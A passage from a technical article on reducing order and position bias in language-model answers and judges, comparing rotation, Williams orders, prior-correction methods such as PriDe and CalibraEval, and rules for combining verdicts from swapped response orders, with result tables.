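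The same thing happens in longer lists, because rotation never changes the circular order of any three items. There are 3 independent cycles with four options, 10 with six and 36 with ten. Rotation removes none of their effect, while averaging over random orders removes more of it as passes are added, so rotation can be worse for long lists. With ten options, rotation left 15.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's order variance and ten random orders left 9.7%. Rotation was worse than random orders on six of the seven models that Yuan and Yuan tested with ten options, though mostly by a small margin.

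### Williams orders

Reversing every order in a rotation removes the cycles but doubles the number of passes. For an even number of options, Williams orders remove them in K passes. The statistician E. J. Williams published the design in 1949 for experiments in which the effect of one treatment carries over into the next. One set for four items is

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB.

The four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every item in each slot exactly once. The third order reverses the first and the fourth reverses the second, so every item precedes every other item in exactly two orders, and all precedence cycles cancel. Each of the twelve ordered pairs of neighbours also occurs exactly once. For example, B comes directly after A only in ABDC.

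The set of four rotations of ABCD has neither of the last two properties. A comes before B in three of the orders, and A is next to B in three but never next to C.

You can build a set for any even K by writing down the first item and then taking the remaining items alternately from the front and back of the list. For six items, this gives ABFCED. Replacing every item with the one that follows it in the original list, with A following the last item, gives the next order, and you repeat this step until there are K orders.

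An intermediate option between rotation and Williams orders is to use every second rotation together with the reverse of each. For four items, this gives ABCD, CDAB, DCBA and BADC. The table compares the options.

| Set of orders | Passes | Items balanced over slots | Each pair balanced for which comes first | Neighbours balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | any number | no | no | no |
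| One order and its reversal | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Random reversal pairs | K (even) | no | yes | no |
| Rotation | K | yes | no | no |
| Every second rotation, with reversals | K (even) | yes | yes | no |
| Williams orders | K (even) | yes | yes | yes |

There is some evidence that an item's neighbours affect how it is judged. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) use Williams orders for batches of items scored in one prompt. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

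Williams orders do not remove every order effect. Four options have 24 possible orders, so an arbitrary order effect has 23 independent dimensions once the overall average is set aside. Yuan and Yuan prove that a rotation and a Williams set each leave exactly five of these dimensions untouched. The five left by rotation include all three precedence cycles, while those left by Williams orders contain only effects more complicated than slots, pairwise precedence and immediate neighbours. Switching from one set to the other therefore changes which effects remain but not the number of dimensions, and whether that helps depends on how simple the order effects in real models are.

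### Results on seven models

Yuan and Yuan tested this on seven open models, using 500 six-option questions from MMLU-Pro and again reading the answer letter directly. They built each set from randomly drawn starting orders and estimated the average over all 720 orders from a separate random sample of 64. The first five columns of figures show the percentage of order variance left after six passes. The last two show the pairwise flip rate, which is how often two averaged decisions on the same question differ when their sets start from different random orders.

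| Model | Random orders | Random reversal pairs | Rotation | Every second rotation, reversed | Williams | Flips, rotation | Flips, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
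| Nemotron-3-30B | 16.7 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 28.1 | 20.2 |

Williams orders left less order variance than rotation on every model. On the two strongest, the 2026 releases Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, they cut the Brier excess by 61.2% (from 0.0081 to 0.0032) and 40.0% (from 0.0208 to 0.0125) relative to rotation. These reductions are small in absolute terms because rotation had already removed 86% and 89% of the order variance.

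Most of the improvement seems to come from the reversals. Averaging over every second rotation and its reversal works nearly as well as averaging over Williams orders, even though it leaves neighbours unbalanced. On the two strongest models, Williams orders improved on it by only 10.9% and 10.0%. This gain may not come from balancing neighbours alone, because the two sets of orders also differ in which complicated effects they leave in the average.

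The difference is easier to see in the answers, where flips fell by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points on all seven models. On the two strongest models, however, roughly one decision in ten still changed with the starting order. A small Brier excess limits such changes only when the leading option is well ahead. If an option leads by γ in the average over all orders, the chance that a smaller average picks another option is at most 2 × (Brier excess) / γ². For a lead of 0.20, an excess of 0.008 gives a limit of 40% and an excess of 0.003 gives 15%. For a lead of 0.05, both limits exceed 100% and are therefore uninformative.

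Williams orders also left less order variance than rotation on every model with eight and ten options. On Qwen3.8-27B, they left 4.3% with eight options and 4.2% with ten, while rotation left 13.8% and 15.5%. Another starting arrangement did slightly better. For six items it is ACBEFD, which the user then steps through the list in the same way. It has all the balance properties of Williams orders and left less order variance on five of the seven models with six options, and on all seven with eight and ten. In the standard Williams arrangement, items two slots apart are always neighbors in the original circular list. Yuan and Yuan suggest that the other arrangement does better because it spreads these pairs more widely.

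The pattern also held when models judged responses. In RewardBench 2, a judge picks the best of four candidate responses, so Yuan and Yuan could run all 24 orders and calculate exactly how much order variance was left after four passes.

| Judge | Random reversal pairs | Rotation | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.4% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
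| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 13.0% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

With two passes, averaging an order and its reversal gave fewer flips than averaging two adjacent rotations for all five judges, although the gap was about a point or less for Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-Hybrid-7B. The Gemma result needs some caution because the four answer letters received only 30% of that model's next-token probability on this task.

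### Limits of the evidence

The main reason to use Williams orders is stability, as the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak. Pooled over the seven models, they were 0.69 points more accurate than rotation on MMLU-Pro. If the two sets were equally accurate, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time, which is above the 1% threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. The differences for single models ranged from −0.35 to +2.05 points, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the responses on which order mattered, Williams orders lowered its flips from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points.

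The accuracy test was one of eight that Yuan and Yuan specified before the main runs, and five of the eight failed. Another of the failed tests concerned whether cycles explain rotation's weaker result. On Qwen3.8-27B, rotation did slightly worse than random reversal pairs, and the measured size of the cycles implied that it would have done better without them. But the gap between rotation and reversal pairs was too small to pass the corrected test (p = 0.146), so the claim that rotation lost because of the cycles is unconfirmed. Rotation provably preserves cycles, but how much they matter in a given model remains uncertain.

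The other three failures were about prediction. A 100-question probe ranked the sets of orders worse than a simple rule that did not depend on the model. Including the cycles in the forecasts did not improve them, and precedence effects measured with one judging prompt did not improve predictions for another prompt.

The result relevant to choosing orders is the main comparison of Brier excess on the two strongest models, which passed. Two forecasting tests also passed, but simple guesses did about as well. Yuan and Yuan sealed their plan themselves, without an outside timestamp, so it is somewhat weaker than a public preregistration.

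Exact balance may also matter little once there are many passes. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models choose a score from a five-point rubric and averaged ten passes over each item. Ten balanced orders gave detectably better results than ten passes in one fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, but did not differ detectably from ten random orders in 10 of the 12. Ten random orders already remove about nine-tenths of the order variance, which leaves little for a better design to remove. The experiment balanced only the positions of the scores, so it did not test what reversals or balanced neighbours would add.

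### Why an audit needs other orders

A common way to audit a model for order sensitivity is to run a rotation and measure how much the probabilities vary. The audit misses exactly the effects that an average over the same orders leaves behind. The reason is the usual decomposition of variance. Each order's squared distance from the overall average splits, on average over the set, into its distance from the set's own average and the distance of that set average from the overall one. With a random starting order,

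order variance = expected variance within the set + Brier excess.

The audit measures only the first term on the right. In the three-item example, A scored 0.50 in all three rotations, so a rotation audit would show perfect stability even though reversing the list changes the answer.

For the seven models on MMLU-Pro, rotation audits captured 86% to 95% of the order variance and Williams audits 91% to 98%. The gap is larger for flips, to which the equation does not apply. Ok and colleagues ran some models on all 24 orders of four options and found an average flip rate of 47.2%, against 37.7% for the rotation. About one in ten questions that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four. The rotation still ranked the models almost identically, so it is adequate for comparing them, but it is not enough to show that a particular answer is stable.

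Better orders barely help an audit that counts flips. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, four rotations detected 73.5% of the questions that flipped in any of the 24 orders, and four Williams orders detected 73.8%. To find the order effects that remain after averaging, an auditor has to test orders that weren't included in the average, as Zhang and colleagues did when they reversed the list before a second rotation.

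### Odd numbers of options

A set of K Williams orders for K options exists only when K is even. For any three options A, B and C, every order meets either one or two of the conditions "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A", and the two kinds of order can balance only if the number of orders is even. Placing each option in each slot equally often also requires the number of orders to be a multiple of K. For odd K, meeting both requirements therefore takes at least 2K orders, and a rotation together with the reversal of each of its orders is enough. Three options need all six possible orders, and five options need ten, whereas six options need only six.

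Tests with five options are common, and they usually use fewer than all 120 possible orders. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026) tests audio models on sets of five recordings, using five orders that put each recording in each position once. It notes that the neighbouring recordings still change.

Yuan and Yuan recommend the 2K-order set for odd K but tested only even values of K. If ten passes are too many for a five-option question, the choice is between a rotation, which removes slot preferences but keeps the cycles, and two random reversal pairs, which take four passes and remove the cycles but keep slot preferences. Rotation is probably better, because with the same number of passes it left less order variance than random reversal pairs for all five judges with four options and for five of the seven models with six.

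## Estimating a fixed letter preference and dividing it out

If a model favours option A by about the same amount on every question, order averaging cancels the same preference anew for each one. Prior correction measures this preference, called the letter prior, on a small sample of questions, then removes it from the model's answers to the rest, each of which needs only a single pass. Later papers usually test the version called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023.

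### Separating the letter from the content

PriDe treats the probability of a letter as a product. Let q_t(j) be the probability the model gives to letter j in rotation t, and let o be the option that stands at j in that rotation. Then

q_t(j) = L(j) · C(o) / Z_t

where L(j) is the letter prior, C(o) is the model's belief in option o judged on content alone, and Z_t is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

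log q_t(j) = log L(j) + log C(o) − log Z_t

which is the same sum of a content term and a slot term that allows a rotation to cancel a slot preference. Order averaging follows one option through all the letters. PriDe stays at one letter and averages over the options that pass through it. Every option stands at letter j once in K rotations, so

(1/K) · Σ log q_t(j) = log L(j) + (1/K) · Σ log C(i) − (1/K) · Σ log Z_t.

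The last two terms are the same for every letter, so converting the averages back to probabilities cancels them and leaves only L(j). The calculation doesn't depend on which option is correct, so it needs no answer key.

In the two-option example, X has a content score of 0.4, Y has 0, and the first slot adds 1.0. The first letter leads the second by 1.4 when X comes first and by 0.6 when Y does. The average lead is 1.0, which equals the slot bonus and corresponds to a letter prior of 0.73 for the first letter and 0.27 for the second. Subtracting 1.0 from the first letter's score gives X a lead of 0.4 in either order, so a single pass is enough to pick X.

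### The procedure

PriDe handles a set of questions in five steps:

1. Draw a small random share of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Run each of these in all K rotations, and answer it by averaging each option's probabilities.
3. For each of these questions, average the logarithms of the probabilities letter by letter, and turn the result into that question's letter prior.
4. Average these priors over the sample.
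5. Run every remaining question once, in its original order, divide each letter's probability by the averaged prior, and pick the letter with the highest result.

With four options and a 5% sample, this takes 1.15 passes per question on average.

In the last order of the radiator question, the model gave 0.68 to light at A and 0.32 to heat at D. Suppose the estimated prior were 0.45 for A and 0.183 for each of the other letters. Dividing by it would give light 0.68 / 0.45 = 1.5 and heat 0.32 / 0.183 = 1.7, so heat would win. The same prior would also correct the answers in the second and third orders, where A led by less. But if the prior were 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others, light would still win the last order by 1.7 to 1.6. A correction of roughly the right size can therefore still leave the answer to a close question dependent on the order.

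### One prior for every question

PriDe gives exact results only under four assumptions:

- A letter multiplies the odds of every option by the same factor, whatever the option says.
- The model's belief in an option's content does not depend on the order, so neighbours and precedence have no effect.
- A question's letter prior stays the same when its options move.
- All questions share one letter prior.

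Averaging logarithms over a rotation relies on all of these except the shared prior.

A second question might have the same contents, X at 0.4 and Y at 0, but a first-slot bonus of only 0.2. The correction would still subtract 1.0 from whichever option comes first.

| Order | X's lead before correction | X's lead after correction | Choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.6 | −0.4 | Y |
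| Y first | 0.2 | 1.2 | X |
| Average of the two orders | 0.4 | 0.4 | X |

The model chose X in both orders before the correction but chose whichever option came second afterwards, so the correction created order sensitivity. Averaging the two orders gives X with or without the correction.

A better estimate of the prior would not solve this. On the first question with Y first, the first letter leads by 0.6, but the content favours the option at the second letter. On the second question with X first, the first letter also leads by 0.6, and the content favours the option at that letter. Both passes produce letter probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so no rule that uses only the letter probabilities of one pass can get both questions right. Telling them apart requires showing the model the options in another order.

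The main uncertainty about prior correction is therefore how much real questions differ in this way. In support of a shared prior, Zheng and colleagues report that the estimate hardly changes when it comes from 20% of the questions instead of 2%. This is good evidence that a small sample is enough to estimate the average, but little evidence that individual questions are close to that average, because the mean of a few hundred values is usually stable even when the values vary widely.

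In a more direct test, Ok and colleagues first checked whether the estimated prior reflects a real preference by dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters. The real prior cut the positional skew by about 36% on average, while the scrambled prior raised it by about 34%. The flip rate changed little, falling by about 2% with the real prior and rising by about 7% with the scrambled one.

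On benchmarks with at least three options, the flip rate changed little because applying PriDe to every rotation made 3.5% of questions stop flipping but 2.7% start. Some real questions therefore behave like the second example. Ok and colleagues do not separate the possible causes, which include differences between questions, error in the estimated prior, and order effects that do not fit the product model. Among questions that had been flipping, the correction reduced the proportion of answers on the model's favourite letter from 34.9% to 22.8%, which is close to an even share.

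The effects on individual answers are also mixed. With llama-30B on MMLU, Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe changed 11.8% of answers. Of those, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. PriDe can make a right answer wrong even when it estimates the letter prior accurately, because some of the original answers were right only because the correct option was at a favoured letter. The model usually had low confidence in the answers that PriDe changed, and the new answer was typically one of its top two choices before the correction, since correcting for a modest prior can overturn only a small lead.

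### Content-free prompts

Measuring a model's preference and dividing by it is an older idea than PriDe. In 2021, people usually gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, noticed that the examples and their order pushed the model towards certain labels. They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review, then put the text "N/A" where the next review should be. A model with no preference would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

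Contextual calibration divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on an empty input, called the prior. Measuring the prior takes only one extra pass for each prompt design, however many inputs follow. The prior depends on the prompt's examples as well as its labels, so changing the examples requires measuring it again.

It is hard to find an input that really has no content. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with the word "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues chose to average three inputs, "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word, which gave 79.0%.

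The method can fail badly when a prompt has more than one field to fill. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested it on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. Writing "N/A" for both the question and the sentence makes the two match, and the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question. The method treated this lean as a fixed preference, although it came from the supposedly empty content. Accuracy for Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. Filling the fields with random words from the task instead, which took 20 extra passes, raised accuracy only to 65.6%.

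Multiple-choice questions and comparisons of responses also have several fields. A prompt with four options that all read "N/A" is also unusual, and a model's preference among identical options may differ from its preference on real questions. PriDe avoids this problem by estimating the prior from real questions, rotating the options to cancel the effect of their content.

### The average over a batch

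Batch calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed instead, also uses real inputs but runs each of them only once. It averages the model's log score for each label over a batch and subtracts this average from the scores of every input. The estimate needs no passes beyond those that answer the questions. It can also be updated as further batches arrive:

new prior = n/(n + 1) · old prior + 1/(n + 1) · average of the latest batch

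where n is the number of batches so far. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong performance with PaLM 2-S. Over 13 classification tasks, the average accuracy of that model was 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. Most of these tasks had only two or three labels, so a larger set of options might need a larger batch.

Without rotation, averaging the probabilities for each letter cancels the effect of content only if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Suppose 70% of the correct answers in a two-option batch are at A, and the model answers every question correctly with complete certainty. It has no letter preference, but its average probability for A is 0.70. On a later question where it gives A 0.65, dividing by the averages yields 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93 for A and 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17 for B, so the correction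 changes the answer from A to B even though there was no preference to correct. Shuffling the options of every question before its single pass largely prevents this without adding any passes. Shuffling is not possible when the labels have fixed meanings, such as "positive" and "negative".

Ok and colleagues tested a variant that divides by each letter's mean probability over all rotations of the sampled questions. Rotation balances the content, but averaging probabilities rather than their logarithms can understate the preference, especially on questions where the model is confident. In the first two-option example, the first letter gets 0.80 and 0.65 in the two orders, and the mean of 0.72 implies a bonus of 0.96 instead of 1.0. If X led on content by 3.0 rather than 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.12, and their mean would imply a bonus of only 0.20.

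In practice, this did not make the variant worse. On benchmarks with at least three options, it cut the skew by about 39%, against 32% for PriDe, and caused fewer questions to start flipping (1.3% against 2.7%). This is possibly because PriDe gives full weight to questions on which the model is confident, and the priors from those questions may not suit the close questions that a correction can change. However, when Ok and colleagues added preferences of known shape to the recorded logits, PriDe largely removed all of them, while the variant only partly removed a preference for outer letters over inner ones.

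In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) use the same average as a target. They search for letter weights that make the corrected probabilities, averaged over questions and orders, equal for all letters. They measure the remaining bias by how much the probabilities of a question's options differ between two orders. For FlanT5-11B, a Google model from 2022, fixed weights cut this measure from 0.38–0.44 to 0.14–0.16 when the model compared two summaries of an article. On three sets of exam questions, the weights left it almost unchanged, at 0.11 to 0.20. With two Llama-2 models, the weights also helped little on exam questions and usually helped more on summaries.

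The difference fits the idea that a shared prior works best when the questions resemble one another. Every summary comparison used nearly the same wording, whereas the exam questions covered many subjects. But the number of options also differed, so the wording may not be the only reason.

All these methods allow a partial correction, which divides by the prior raised to a power between zero and one. In the running example, subtracting 0.5 instead of 1.0 keeps the answer to the second question at X, but the answer to the first still flips. Ok and colleagues found that half strength raised accuracy by 0.40 points and full strength by 0.47, though half strength reduced the skew less. A user with labelled questions can choose the strength that gives the highest accuracy on them. Zhou and colleagues did so with PaLM 2-S and raised its average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

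### A learned curve for judges

When a model judges which of two responses is better, only the probability of A needs correcting, since B gets the rest. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the effects of letter and content multiply. Its method learns a curve g that turns the raw probability of A into a corrected one.

CalibraEval shows the judge each pair of responses in three forms and records the probability of A each time. Call it s0 for the pair as given, s1 when the responses change places but keep their letters, and s2 when they exchange letters. A judge without bias would give s1 = s0 and s2 = 1 − s0. The method looks for the curve that minimises, over all the pairs,

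[g(s0) + g(s2) − 1]² + [g(s0) − g(s1)]² − λ · [g(s0) − g(s2)]².

The first two terms penalise departures from the unbiased pattern. A flat curve at 0.5 would incur no penalty from either term but would make the judge useless, so the last term, with λ set to 0.5, rewards curves that distinguish between the two responses. g can take any shape as long as it never falls as the raw probability rises.

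The extra freedom matters more for the probabilities than for the verdicts. A rising curve crosses one half at a single point, so the verdict depends only on whether the raw probability of A is above that cutoff. PriDe's verdict also depends on a cutoff, which is its estimated prior for A. The two methods' verdicts can differ only because their cutoffs differ, and neither method can settle both of the example questions.

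Li and colleagues compared the corrections on three benchmarks of paired responses. The table shows the average Fleiss's kappa, in percent, which measures how much the verdicts agree across the swaps beyond chance.

| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
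| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration, with "N/A" in place of both responses, made every judge less consistent. CalibraEval gave the most consistent verdicts throughout, but the comparison favours it because the experimenters fitted every correction on the whole test set, and CalibraEval directly minimises the inconsistency they were measuring. Fitting CalibraEval on a tenth of the pairs still produced more than 85% of the full improvement for ChatGPT.

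For Llama-3-8B, CalibraEval beat PriDe by only 1.8 points in the agreement of verdicts, but by 6.6 points in a similar measure for the probabilities (83.4 against 76.8). One would expect this if the shape of the curve mainly affects the probabilities.

PriDe did little for the two strongest judges, and Li and colleagues suggest that its simple product model is the reason. But these judges were already fairly consistent, so any method had less to correct, and CalibraEval improved GPT-4o by only 0.4 points. More consistent verdicts are also not necessarily more accurate. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark used to compare Williams orders, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval.

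### Transfer to other subjects and prompts

An estimated prior is more useful if it also works on questions from other domains. Zheng and colleagues divided MMLU into four domains (science and technology, social science, humanities, and other subjects) and added the science questions of ARC-Challenge as a fifth. They estimated a prior on 5% of the questions in one domain and applied it to another. On average across 20 models, the prior still reduced the differences in accuracy between letters.

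Accuracy, however, fell slightly when the domains were far apart, for example when a prior estimated from the humanities questions was used to correct answers on ARC. The second example question suggests why. If a model leans less strongly towards A in the new domain, correcting with the old prior lowers A's score too much, and a correct answer at A can lose to another option when the scores are close. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again on new questions when the domain shifts predictably. This takes little computation, but the user has to notice the shift. One simple check is to keep running a few questions in all their rotations and compare their letter priors with the one in use.

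The prior depends on the prompt as well as the subject. Llama-30B chose the letter C too rarely without worked examples and too often with five. Dividing by a prior estimated without examples would therefore have raised the probability of C in the five-example prompt, where it was already too high. Priors also transferred slightly less well between domains with five examples. In the experiments on judges, PriDe and CalibraEval both improved results less as the number of examples grew. The examples alone made the judges more consistent, so this may be partly because there was less bias to remove. It is safest to estimate the prior with exactly the prompt used for the real questions, and to estimate it again whenever the model, the labels or the examples change.

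### Why prior correction needs probabilities

Prior correction requires the probability the model assigned to each letter, while a vote over several orders can use the chosen letters alone. If a service returns only the letter A, the correction has to treat A as having probability 1 and every other letter as having probability 0, and dividing by any prior still leaves A with the highest score.

Because gpt-3.5-turbo returned text without probabilities, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used each letter's share of the answers as an estimate of its probability. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for a letter whose true probability is 50%. A letter with a true probability of 1% is missing from about 37% of such sets of 100 answers, and its estimated probability is then zero. PriDe averages logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the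 user has to replace the zeros with some small value, and the choice of that value affects the estimated prior.

Sampling also removes the main advantage of prior correction, which is that each remaining question needs only one pass. The division in the last step uses probabilities, so these questions need many sampled answers each, as those in the estimation sample do. Order averaging makes better use of sampled text. Liusie and colleagues describe a version that draws a new random order before each sampled answer and counts how often each option wins. As the number of answers grows, these shares approach the average over all orders, so additional answers reduce both the effect of order and the sampling noise.

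## Averaging verdicts, scores and rankings

Many judges return only text, such as the name of the better response, a score out of five or a ranked list. A user can still run the judge with several orders and combine the outputs. How to combine them and how much this helps depend on the form of the judgment.

### Two responses, two orders

Two responses have only two possible orders, so averaging two passes gives the average over all orders. The Brier excess is therefore zero, and the flip rate equals the pairwise flip rate. The user only has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict, which happens often.

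Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won about 74% of comparisons between the first drafts, so they had the models rewrite each summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges then each compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They ran the comparison once with the article above the summaries and once with it below.

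| Judge | Flip rate, article first | Flip rate, summaries first | Changed when the same prompt was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The last column comes from a separate run on 50 of the articles, with the summaries first and the prompts unchanged. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's flips are therefore due to the swap. For GPT-OSS-120b, more than half of the flips might have happened without the swap.

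The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-listed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-listed on 1%. With the summaries first, it chose the second-listed summary in both orders on 26% of pairs and the first-listed on 7%. A prior estimated with one layout would have corrected verdicts from the other in the wrong direction.

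Other judges vary just as widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama-3-8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent judgments, 87% of them in favor of the second slot, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language-model judges from 2026 that it tested.

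A judge with no overall preference for either slot can still change its verdict often when the order is swapped. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical responses and found almost no net preference for either slot (at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). But when Claude Sonnet 4 compared real responses in both orders, 33% of its combined verdicts were ties, under a rule that records a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict. Some of these may be ties that the judge itself called. Identical responses are a weak test of order sensitivity because a judge allowed to call a tie can do so.

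### When the two verdicts conflict

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses one of the simplest rules, which keeps a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. This rule is no more accurate than a single pass in a random order. Let p₁ be the chance that the judge picks response X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance when X comes second. A single pass in a random order picks X with probability (p₁ + p₂)/2. With two independent passes and a coin toss for conflicts, the probability is

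p₁p₂ + ½ · [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = (p₁ + p₂)/2.

The second pass shows which verdicts depend on the order, but X wins exactly as often as before.

Another common rule records conflicting verdicts as a tie. If a tie counts as half a point, the expected score is again the same as for a single pass. If it counts as zero, the score falls, which explains much of what Soumik found with this rule. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot responses with human preferences, which can be ties. In each LLMBar pair, one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that exactly match the human label.

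| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the judge is marked wrong on every pair where its two verdicts conflict, including pairs that the single order got right. GPT-4o would lose 11 points, as it did, if about 22% of its verdicts conflicted and the single order was right on half of these. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, but the losses are a reason not to record ties when one response is known to be better, and they do not show that asking twice is harmful.

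A rule gains accuracy from the second pass only if it uses how strongly the judge preferred each response. In the earlier two-option example, the verdicts conflicted, but X's probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35 averaged 0.575, which correctly favored X, the response with better content. If the slot adds the same bonus to either response, the stronger of two conflicting preferences is always for the response with better content.

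*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two approaches on RewardBench, giving half a point for a tie. The judges had to pick a winner in each pass, so each score in the column for combined verdicts is also the average score for a single pass in a random order.

| Judge | Prompt | Verdicts combined | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
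| Llama-3.1-8B | verdict only | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | explanation first | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | verdict only | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | explanation first | 88.4% | 88.6% |

The small judge gained 5 to 10 points. GPT-4o gained less than one, presumably because it had few conflicts to resolve. When Llama-3.1-8B could also answer "equal", the gap was even wider, at 56.7% against 73.1%. These judges are old, and the GPT-4o result is probably the better guide to what a strong current judge would gain.

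Averaged probabilities are also a useful measure of confidence. In the same experiment with an "equal" option, averaging the probabilities and then reporting only the most likely verdict gave a mean squared error of 0.265, compared with 0.240 from combining finished verdicts. Reporting the average itself as a graded preference lowered the error to 0.222.

If a service returns no probabilities, the judge can rate the strength of its preference in words or numbers. Zarei and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 (slight) to 3 (decisive) and, for one analysis, added the signed ratings from the two orders to get a net verdict. They had no human labels, so the accuracy of this rule is unknown.

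It can also be reasonable to leave conflicting verdicts unresolved. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses judges to compare research ideas, reports order-sensitive pairs separately, on the grounds that a symmetric average would hide that the judge could not decide. Only the stable pairs count toward its ranking, but dropping the rest can exaggerate differences. If system X wins 40 pairs in both orders, system Y wins 20, and 40 conflict, X has won 67% of the stable pairs but only 60% of all pairs when each conflict counts as half a win. Under either rule, the two verdicts on a pair are one observation, and counting them as two independent ones makes the results look more certain than they are.

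A further call could also settle a conflict, though there is little evidence on how well this works. A judge that answers consistently will repeat the verdict it gave earlier for whichever order is used, so the extra call has to add something new, such as a different judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* suggests passing some verdicts to a second judge, but its main advice for position bias is to average the probabilities from both orders.

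### Letting the judge answer "equal"

Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparison with an "equal" option, which could prevent conflicts because the judge no longer has to choose when it sees no difference. The judge can now contradict itself by picking different winners in the two orders, which is a reversal, or by picking a winner in one order and answering "equal" in the other. The bracketed figures in the table are for reversals alone.

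| Judge | Article first, forced choice | Article first, "equal" allowed | Summaries first, forced choice | Summaries first, "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% (24.0%) | 45.9% | 42.8% (42.1%) |
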